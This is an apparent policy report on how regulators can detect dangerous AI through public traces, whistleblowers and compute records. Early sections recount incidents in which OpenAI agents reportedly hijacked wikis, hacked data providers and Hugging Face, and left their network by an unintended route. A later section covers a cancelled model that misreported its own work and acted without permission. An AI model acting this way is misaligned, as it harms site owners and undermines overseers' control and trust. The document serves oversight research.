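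In a post on the RubyGems attack (2026), Willison lists clues linking it to OpenAI. Many packages had "oai" in their name or their author's details, and the code looked AI-written. The agents also fetched the same kind of material as the wiki agents, using similar tricks. Willison finds this similarity the most convincing clue, because OpenAI had by then admitted that the wiki agents were its own. A confirmed case gives investigators a reliable sample to compare with older, unexplained ones.

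Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, and their collaborators made a similar comparison with records from urlquery.net, a service that scans web addresses for threats (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*). They found tens of thousands of requests that apparently came from AI agents, going back at least to 6 March, with weaker signs of activity from November 2025. In May and June the agents tried to hack three providers of public data, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government body. The researchers saw no sign that any attempt had succeeded.

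The researchers linked two of the three attempts to the wiki agents by their shared targets, tactics and timing. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. The researchers think the prime minister's account probably overlaps with theirs of the Australian case.

These attempts are better evidence of a dangerous propensity than the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had given the agents in that breach hacking exercises, so their hacking is less surprising. The agents in the Transluce study seem to have been looking up statistics, and turned to hacking when ordinary methods failed.

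The four discoveries took very different lengths of time:

| Case | Activity began (2026) | First outsider known to notice | First public link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| urlquery.net | By 6 March | Transluce's team, by September | 23 September, for part of the activity |
| RubyGems | By 11 May | RubyGems' security team, by 12 May | 11 September |
| DseWiki | 24 May | A moderator, on 2 June | 4 September |
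| Hugging Face | 9 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 21 July |

In three of the four cases, somebody outside OpenAI noticed a problem within about nine days. It then took months to work out that an AI company's agents were responsible, except at Hugging Face, which found out quickly because OpenAI compared records with it.

### Where this evidence can mislead

Forgery will probably become a bigger problem. Before September 2026, a prankster or competitor would have had little reason to fill a forgotten wiki with thousands of messages in OpenAI's name. Now that the agents' names and phrases are public, anybody can copy them. Regulators should therefore give more weight to records that somebody else stored before the first reports appeared.

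The searches were also bound to turn up mostly OpenAI's agents, because they started from traces those agents had left. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models hacked real systems during testing. A count of known traces for each company would therefore be a poor measure of whose models behave worst. Agents that identify their maker are also easier to catch, and a model that concealed its origin would leave investigators with much less evidence.

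A lack of reports should not reassure a regulator much, because many victims never look or do not understand what they have seen. The operator of DseWiki spent hours deleting the messages, as most people would with spam. The owners of several of the obscure sites found later did not reply to Reuters. "We have no idea how much is out there," Von Arx said.

Even a genuine trace gives only partial information. Von Arx and colleagues could read what the agents posted but not the models' private reasoning, which OpenAI keeps. They could not tell whether the agents were in training or being tested. An outside regulator may be able to identify the company but will probably have to ask it which model was responsible and what instructions the model had.

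This evidence arrives only after an incident has done harm, which is the most common objection to it, but a small incident may come before a larger one. RubyGems reported being attacked two months before the Hugging Face breach, and the wiki's moderator noticed the first messages more than five weeks before the breach. Von Arx and colleagues believe that different groups of agents were responsible for the wiki and the breach, so stopping one group would not necessarily have stopped the other. Still, if a regulator had traced either of the earlier incidents to OpenAI in June, it could have asked what else the company's agents were doing. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" from the company itself.

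Even a few thousand messages signed with a company's name seem enough to justify asking the company whether the agents that sent them are its own, since it can check its logs and little harm is done if the suspicion is wrong. Before searching the company's offices or restricting a model, officials should have evidence that is hard to forge, such as stolen credentials that appear in both the victim's records and the company's.

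### How a regulator could get better traces

Volunteers found most of this evidence on public pages. A regulator could hire people to do the same work, which would require hardly any legal powers. According to *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026), members of the European Parliament responded to the wiki story by urging the AI Office to use its new powers instead of letting companies report on themselves.

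Keeping the evidence is more urgent, because victims naturally want to clean up. DseWiki stores every edit longer than 64 characters, so the researchers could rebuild most of the deleted pages, but some could not be recovered. A regulator could advise site owners to save a copy before deleting anything, and ask cloud companies to preserve their records of which customer was using a given address at a given time. An Azure address is weak evidence on its own, but combined with Microsoft's records it could be close to proof. Officials would need a legal power to see those records, though, and a regulator whose powers cover only AI developers might have to go through the police.

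Victims also need somewhere to report incidents. Hugging Face went to the police, while a member of the RubyGems team posted on social media. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, would not tell Reuters whether he had contacted the authorities, and said that OpenAI had not contacted him. Staff at a single reporting desk could have compared the RubyGems packages with the wiki messages in June. Most reports would concern ordinary spam or human criminals, so the staff would need confirmed examples of agent activity for comparison.

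Automated collections of news reports are a poor substitute. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise incidents. The monitor produced at least two records of the wiki case, both with the wrong year. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start to May 2023, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. An official who relied on these records might think there were two incidents and that neither was recent.

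Once the desk had a credible report, it could send the relevant addresses, names and times to every large developer and ask each to search its own logs. OpenAI and Hugging Face solved their case in much this way, within a day of OpenAI getting in touch. The regulator would not need to suspect any particular company, since it would ask them all the same question. A guilty company might lie, but that would be risky if an employee or another victim could later contradict it.

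Regulators could also require agents to identify themselves, preferably through a signed label that the developer's network attaches to everything they send. Site owners could use the label to check who sent a message, whereas a name the agent types may be false. Such a label would probably have exposed the wiki agents in May, because OpenAI had given them web access and most of their posts came from one cloud service. It would have been less useful to Hugging Face, whose attackers left OpenAI's network by a route the company had not meant to provide and then worked partly through other organisations' accounts.

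## Employees and leaked evaluations

An employee can know about a dangerous model long before customers or victims do, and may be the only source of evidence about a model that the company keeps in-house. A suppressed test result is even harder for outsiders to find, because a failed test usually leaves no trace on anyone else's systems. Only the people who ran the test, read the results or decided what to publish will know about it.

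Bommasani and colleagues recommend protecting whistleblowers partly for this reason. People familiar with the matter have already helped Reuters report on the German wiki.

But an employee has to decide to speak, and may lose a lot by doing so. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

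### Thirty whistleblowers

There are too few known AI whistleblowers to support a statistical study, so the best evidence comes from other industries. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly sampled 30 cases from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit, and the other by Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. The researchers typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews and press reports to fill in 58 details. Where the record was incomplete, they gave a range, such as retaliation in 17 to 20 of the 30 cases (57% to 67%).

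At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and about four-fifths of those were mid-level employees or executives. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last one to somebody outside. A regulator may therefore hear from an employee only after the company has ignored or punished them. Reporting internally first delays the evidence, but it normally leaves emails that officials can check.

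At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That is fairly quick given that the wrongdoing typically lasted about three years, but it is slow compared with the pace of AI releases. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release the next version in October.

A regulator cannot use the study to estimate how often tips are true. Beri and Baker admit that they sampled only people who succeeded in exposing something, which leaves out those who kept quiet or whose reports went nowhere, and that their lists favour famous cases. The bias towards fame probably helps explain why only 13% sought anonymity. It may also inflate the figure for retaliation, because sackings are more newsworthy. Even a representative sample of 30 would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points on a figure like 57%.

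The study gives better evidence about why employees may stay silent. At least 43% of these whistleblowers worried about retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anybody would act on their report. They reported anyway, but others with the same fears presumably did not. A regulator that hears nothing from a company's staff has therefore learned very little about the company's models.

### Where an employee can report

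Whistleblower laws mostly work by forbidding retaliation. Each one defines what an employee must believe to qualify.

| Law | People it covers | What they must believe | Where they may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | With reasonable cause, that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues |
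| EU whistleblower directive | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors and former staff | On reasonable grounds, that the information is true and concerns a breach the directive covers | The company, national authorities, EU bodies, and in limited cases the public |
| New York labour law | Current and former employees, and contractors | Reasonably, that the employer is breaking the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies |
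| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Current and former employees, and contractors | Reasonably, that there is a security weakness, a breach of federal law or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Managers, regulators, the Justice Department, Congress |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues criticise this threshold as too high. However, an employee does not have to show a risk that large if they can point to a breach of SB 53 itself. Hiding a bad evaluation result might be a breach, because the act requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model and forbids materially false statements about such risks.

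SB 53's narrow definition of who qualifies for whistleblower protection may be a bigger gap. It covers employees whose jobs involve managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which are events that developers must report under the law, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. A researcher who trains models and happens to see an alarming test result may not qualify. California's general whistleblower statute covers employees in any job, and LawAI, a legal research institute, considers it the most important existing protection for staff at frontier companies. But it protects reports of lawbreaking, so it does not help an employee who finds a danger that breaks no law.

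In Europe, the AI Act extends the whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive covers reasonable suspicions, including those about breaches that have not happened yet but are very likely to. It also protects people who go to the press, though usually only if they reported first and nobody acted in time, or if they reasonably believe that the public faces an imminent danger. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an online reporting tool that lets people send documents and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Follow-up questions are especially useful for AI, because an official who receives a worrying percentage can ask how many tests it came from. But a European court can do little for an employee dismissed in San Francisco, where both OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

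The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of publicly traded companies, but only if their disclosure concerns fraud or a breach of securities rules. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's agents might break out of their test and warned a government body. It is unclear whether any current law would have protected that employee.

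The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025, would fill much of this gap. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back, with back pay and compensation, according to a Grassley statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. Commentators differ on the standard an employee's belief must meet. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, writes that employees need only act in good faith. AIWI (2026), a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, describes it as reasonable belief, which is stricter because an honest but absurd belief would fail. AIWI backs the bill but notes a limit in its wording. The bill covers a company's failure "to appropriately respond" to a danger, so an employee would need to believe both that the danger exists and that the company has mishandled it.

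Congress has not passed the bill, which is still with a Senate committee, according to PolicySoup's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. By mid-October the House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The whistleblower text will become law this way only if the final version includes it. A new Congress, with a Democratic majority, takes over in January (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*), and bills still pending then lapse.

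### Why the regulator needs more than the employee does

These laws deliberately require little of the employee, because lawmakers decided that employees should not suffer retaliation for an honest mistake. The regulator, however, has to decide whether to impose a burden on a company that may have done nothing wrong.

Suppose ten employees at different companies make reasonable reports, and three of them are right. The law should protect all ten, since otherwise the three might have kept quiet. A regulator could fairly ask all ten companies for documents, but if it ordered them all to withdraw a model, it would be wrong seven times. If a report qualifies for protection, the employee had sensible reasons for making it, but officials still have to assess how likely it is to be true.

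A report can also be true without qualifying for protection. The employee may have gone to a journalist, whom SB 53 does not list as a recipient, or may hold a job the law does not cover. Some tips may be anonymous, and American courts have rules about how far these can justify action.

Under New York's law and the proposed federal one, an employee can report a serious danger that breaks no rule. But many enforcement powers require a breach, so the official who receives the report may have a convincing warning and no power to act on it. In the EU, by contrast, the employee has to consider whether the danger amounts to a breach of EU law, which is hard to judge without a lawyer.

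### Checking a leaked evaluation

Sometimes an insider sends a document, such as an internal report on a model's safety test results. A document has an advantage over testimony because its contents do not depend on the sender's memory. But language models can write a convincing fake report in minutes, so a professional appearance is weak evidence that a document is authentic.

Officials should ask for the original file rather than a screenshot, because the file may record dates and authors. They should also keep a log of everyone who has handled it. A forger can edit the recorded dates and authors, so officials should also compare the contents with information from other sources. If the company has released the model, its system card will describe many of the same tests, and a genuine report should match the published figures where they overlap. If the document mentions an outside testing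 firm, officials can check with that firm.

Details that an outsider could not have known are better evidence. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) mentions that OpenAI uses the phrase "scope authorization" for whether a model asks permission before going further with a task. If OpenAI had not already published the phrase, a document that used it correctly would have been fairly convincing before the article appeared, but anyone could have copied it afterwards.

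Officials can also ask the company. Its reply is useful because a company that answers an information request falsely risks a fine under the AI Act. But if officials name the document in their request, the company will know that somebody leaked it. Some companies give each recipient a slightly different copy of a sensitive file to identify leakers. Officials can reduce the risk of exposing the leaker by requesting every safety test from a period of several months and by not quoting the leaked text.

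Even a genuine document can mislead. It may be a draft, or describe an early version of the model that the company has since corrected, or report a test with the safeguards switched off. A leaked figure is particularly hard to interpret without the method behind it. Suppose that a leaked slide shows a new model deceiving users in 6% of tests and its predecessor in 3%. The rate has apparently doubled, but the standard error of the difference (roughly, how far chance alone would typically move it) depends on n, the number of tests of each model:

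standard error = √(0.06 × 0.94/n + 0.03 × 0.97/n)

The slide would look the same whether each model was tested 100 times or 10,000 times. With 100 tests of each, the standard error is about 2.9 percentage points, so a gap of 3 points could easily be luck. With 10,000 tests of each, it is about 0.29 points, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

If the slide left out the predecessor's score, officials could not tell whether the new model was better or worse than one already in public use. They would also need the instructions the model received, since changing the wording can greatly alter the result, as it did in the British tests of GPT-6 Astra. If another model graded the answers, they would need to know how often its grades were wrong. A single leaked figure is therefore usually too little to justify restricting the model, but it is a good reason to request the full report, which the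 company should be able to produce quickly.

### Using material taken in breach of confidence

Employees who leak evaluations usually break a confidentiality agreement. Authorities in both Europe and the United States can often use the material anyway.

In 1973 Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, told the European Commission how the company was suppressing competition in the vitamin market. The Commission fined Roche in 1976. During the investigation, officials had given Roche's subsidiaries copies of internal documents that Adams had supplied, and Roche used them to identify him. Switzerland arrested Adams and convicted him of economic espionage. In 1985 the European Court of Justice held the Commission liable for half of the harm he had suffered from being identified. The case gives officials good reason to be careful about showing a company documents that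 an employee leaked.

European courts mainly ask whether evidence is reliable. In *Goldfish*, a 2016 case about a price-fixing cartel among shrimp traders, the EU's General Court let the European Commission use phone calls that one trader had secretly recorded, even if recording them had been illegal. The Commission had found the recordings during a lawful inspection.

In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), the US Supreme Court let federal prosecutors keep and use papers that private individuals had stolen from a man's office, because no official had taken part in the theft. A court might rule differently if officials had asked an employee to copy files, since it could treat the employee as the government's agent. Accepting a leaked document is therefore much safer for a regulator than asking an employee for one.

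A regulator can also avoid much of the problem by treating the leak as a lead. If it uses its ordinary powers to demand the same report from the company, it can base its case on the company's copy and needs the leak only to justify the demand.

### A cancelled release and two resignations

Three events in the autumn of 2026 show how much the value of inside information depends on its detail. On 28 September, Zeff reported in the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI was dropping GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because of concerns that researchers had raised during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two areas: it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes trying to use outside tools even when that might be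 unsafe.

This disclosure is specific, covering a named model, two kinds of behaviour and a comparison with an earlier model. A senior employee confirmed it on the record, so a regulator would not need to authenticate anything before asking OpenAI for the test results.

But the published accounts give no scores. If OpenAI reused the test in which GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target, a single failure by the new model would count as a decline. The accounts also differ in ways that would matter to an official. Zeff writes that the model showed "higher levels of deception", while Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) refers to "high levels", which could describe a much worse model. Zeff also reports that OpenAI scrapped the release to concentrate on future models, while NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry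 faces pressure* (2026) describes a delay.

The disclosure gives reasonable grounds to suspect a dangerous propensity, because OpenAI itself found the behaviour and judged it bad enough to cancel a release. It is weak evidence of a breach, since a safety policy should lead a developer to hold back an unreliable model. A regulator would learn most by asking whether OpenAI's employees still use the model, and with what permissions. The regulator should also avoid treating OpenAI as more suspect than a rival that said nothing, or companies will learn to keep such decisions quiet.

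Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post on X on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026) quotes his charge that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. Hopkins adds that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him.

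*Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) cites a report that the resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan AI safety bill under negotiation in the Senate. That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

But the charges that Hopkins quotes do not identify a model, a test or a broken rule, and Anthropic could not hand over a file that would settle whether it was "acting responsibly". Someone who believes that the whole industry is reckless might well resign whether or not their employer's latest model had failed a test, so the resignation has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence about any particular model. It supports a general law, or routine checks on every company, better than it supports an investigation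 of one company.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI lies somewhere in between. Digital Market Reports wrote in October 2026 that Robinson, who had led the writing of the company's safety reports, called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's criticism is as general as Coxon's, but somebody with that job would probably know whether the company had left a bad result out of a system card, and an official could ask. An answer that named a test and gave a rough date could justify an information request, even though the resignation alone would not.

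### Grudges, partial knowledge and trade secrets

Companies often suggest that a whistleblower is just a disgruntled employee. Beri and Baker found a grudge in at least 10 of their 30 cases and could rule one out in only 11. But at least 26 of the whistleblowers had moral motives, so some must have had both. EU lawmakers responded to the objection by making motive irrelevant to whether the directive protects a whistleblower.

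A grudge gives an employee a reason to exaggerate, so it should lower officials' confidence in an unsupported accusation. The grudge matters much less if the employee supplies a document that officials can authenticate. The 30 cases do not show that people with grudges are usually right, because the sample included no failed accusations.

A more serious worry is that employees may have incomplete information. An engineer may see a bad result without knowing that a colleague has fixed the problem. Beri and Baker found that at least 90% of the whistleblowers they studied had "complete" knowledge of the wrongdoing, but they count anyone who understood its general scope and nature. Their sample probably also favours well-informed people, whose reports are more likely to succeed. The usual reply is that the regulator can find out the rest, which works if the employee can say which test they saw,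 when, and who else knows about it. Because the employee may be missing something, officials should also hear the company's explanation before they do anything drastic.

Another objection is that better protection or rewards for whistleblowers would bring many false reports. Beri and Baker favour rewards, and argue that false tips do little harm as long as they rarely lead to penalties. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to only 47 people. The other tips were not all false, since an award requires a large penalty and can take years. But the Commission still had to read them, and critics say its team of 30 to 50 people is far too small. An AI regulator would cover far fewer companies, but it would need staff who can understand an evaluation.

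Companies also have a legitimate interest in their trade secrets, and a leaked evaluation could help criminals if it describes how to get dangerous instructions out of a model. These are good reasons not to publish an evaluation in full, but weaker reasons not to give it to a regulator, because officials under the AI Act must keep it confidential. American federal law gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official solely to report a suspected violation of law, so an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may not qualify. The EU directive similarly protects people who reasonably believe that they must reveal a secret to expose a breach, but it does not excuse a separate crime committed to get the information, such as hacking into a colleague's account.

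## Compute records

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, a large building to house them and as much electricity as a small city uses. A company can hardly hide the building, even if its staff keep quiet about the model. Chipmakers, cloud companies and electricity suppliers also keep their own records, which the developer cannot edit. Some people therefore consider computing power, or compute, the most objective signal a regulator can get. Regulators don't need a whistleblower or a victim to measure it, and they can start counting chips before training begins. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that governments also use compute to check whether other countries are keeping a treaty.

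### Two thresholds

Lawmakers already use training compute to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", its term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will cross it. Developers can know this before training ends because they allocate compute in advance, according to a recital to the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

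A developer can challenge the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite its training compute, and the Commission can designate a model on other criteria. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" (Slaughter and May, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*) but considers it the best approach for now.

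California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* explains that the department must review this definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that the law covers a model. At present, outsiders mostly have to estimate this.

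### Who holds the records

| Record | Who holds it | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chipmakers, server makers, export authorities | How many chips a buyer could have | Resale, rental and use |
| Cloud bills | Cloud companies and their customers | How many chips a customer used, and when | What the customer ran on them |
| Power contracts | Electricity suppliers, grid operators | The largest load a site can run | The type of chip and who is using it |
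| Satellite images | Imaging companies, which sell them to anyone | Construction progress and cooling equipment | Everything indoors |
| Notifications | The AI Office | The developer's own figure for a named model | Models the developer has not declared |

Of these, only notifications routinely reach an AI regulator. The United States briefly had wider reporting duties. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and very large computing clusters, to the federal government. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies also report foreign customers who trained powerful models. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the cloud proposal became a binding rule. American export controls require licences for many foreign sales of advanced chips, which gives officials some information about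 buyers abroad but little about chips that stay in the country.

State laws have not filled this gap. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on developers. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have covered companies that supply compute. A draft of that bill would have required operators of computing clusters to adopt written procedures for customers who used enough compute to train a covered model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

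The AI Act likewise relies on developers to come forward. European energy rules have required data centres of 500 kilowatts or more to report their electricity use since 2024, but operators do not have to report who is training a model there. So an AI regulator can buy satellite images without anyone's permission, but to get a cloud bill it will usually have to ask the developer for its copy or hope that the cloud company volunteers one.

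### Estimating a training run

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, set out two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it. Meta published the parameter and token counts for Llama 3.1, which anyone can download. With 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the estimate is about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's.

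OpenAI and Anthropic do not usually publish either figure for their leading models, so an outsider has to guess. This is harder because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, a compute estimate that counts all of them will be 20 times too high.

The other method starts from the hardware:

operations ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

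Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, since they spend part of the time waiting for data. Suppose that a regulator learns of a site with 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly that of Nvidia's H100. At 40% utilisation, a run of 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) comes to:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26

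That is three times California's threshold. But if only a fifth of the site's chips were used for this run, the figure falls to about 6.2 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold but still six times the EU's. The other chips might have been serving customers or running small experiments, and the site would look much the same from outside.

The other inputs matter less. The site would still perform 2.3 × 10^26 operations at 30% utilisation and 3.9 × 10^26 at 50%. Officials could estimate the number of chips from the electricity supply. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. Newer chips perform more operations with the same electricity, so an official who assumed the wrong generation could easily be wrong by a factor of two. A company can also spread a run over several sites, so a count at one site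 may be too low.

These errors matter less when the threshold is lower. In the example, a run would need 32% of the site to cross California's threshold but only about 3% to cross the EU's. A run using the whole site would cross the EU's threshold in three days. A rough estimate can therefore give the AI Office reasonable grounds to suspect that a developer has trained a model it should have declared, whereas Californian officials would need to know how the company divided up its chips.

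The Commission's guidelines allow a 30% error in a developer's reported compute, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A developer that honestly reported 9 × 10^24 operations might have used almost 1.2 × 10^25, so officials should give little weight to a small discrepancy near the threshold.

Financial records have the same weakness as a count of chips. Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale is unusually informative, and probably fairly reliable, because companies face heavy penalties for misleading investors. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per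 year*, puts the bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

If half of the $8.9 billion went to research, and each chip like those in the example cost $2 an hour, that half would buy about 3.2 × 10^27 operations, enough for some 30 training runs at California's threshold. An outsider could easily conclude from this that every new Claude model was well above the threshold.

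### Capable models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

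*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned the same day that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models. He said that Anthropic had been recommending 10^25 since June. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believed it trained its models more efficiently. A company that wanted to escape regulation would be unlikely to ask for a lower threshold, which makes the disclosure more credible.

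However, the disclosure covers only "most" models, and the exceptions may be the most important. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's figures were bad news for any treaty that depends on monitoring compute, because a dangerous model might need too little compute to be noticed. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26. backslashN also noted McCandlish's clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not get below the threshold by leaving the later stages of training out of the count.

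Developers can do more with the same compute because they keep finding better training methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of ability, and assumed that a model's ability C depends on its training compute F in this way:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the training methods. Models in the same generation of Meta's Llama share a training recipe, so comparing different sizes within a generation gives an estimate of k, which averaged 0.168 across three generations. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives about 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so each year developers need roughly a sixth as much compute as the year before to reach a given level of ability.

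This estimate is very uncertain. Two Llama generations implied yearly gains of 5 and 4 times, but the third implied 20 times, and the full range runs from no gain to 50 times. The calculation also assumes that large and small models benefit equally from better methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses an older estimate of about 3 times a year.

Either rate would soon make a fixed threshold out of date. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 15 months if the gain is sixfold a year, or in about 25 months if it is threefold. Anthropic's proposal to lower California's threshold would therefore make up for only a year or two of progress. The largest models will probably stay above any fixed threshold for longer, because their developers use about five times more compute each year, according to Bengio and colleagues. But smaller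 models can become dangerous without crossing it.

More compute does not guarantee a more capable model. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap equal to about a year of progress at the frontier. An official who used training compute alone to decide which of the two to investigate would probably have chosen the less capable model.

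Kaplan's article discusses pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after pretraining, as a possible replacement for compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed in November that companies set themselves limits based partly on this loss. Loss is a closer measure of ability than compute is, but Kaplan points out that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Loss would also be of little use to an outside regulator, because only the developer can measure it for an unreleased model.

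### Compute that outsiders cannot see

Some ways of making a model more dangerous use too little compute for a meter or satellite to detect. For example, a developer can train an existing model further for a particular purpose, such as hacking. Training Llama 3.1 on another billion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the original run. The site in the example performs that many in about a minute. SB 53 counts further training by the developer toward the model's total compute, but a regulator who relied on power records would not know it had happened.

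Distillation is also hard to detect, because nobody can tell from outside a data centre where the training data came from. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one, which gives the small model abilities that would otherwise have required a much bigger training run. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation for this reason. The EU's guidelines count the compute a developer spends generating training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, but California's definition does not mention it.

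Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute at run time, for example by having it reason at much greater length or by running many copies at once. Neither threshold counts this extra compute. Electricity records reflect both training and run-time use without separating them, so a sudden rise in consumption might mean a new model or just more customers.

The Hugging Face breach shows that a compute threshold may have little to do with harm. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply to the breach. McCandlish blames reliance on the 10^26 compute threshold, though the breach might not have counted as a critical safety incident anyway, since it injured nobody. Even a perfect record of the training run would not have revealed that OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking with some safeguards off.

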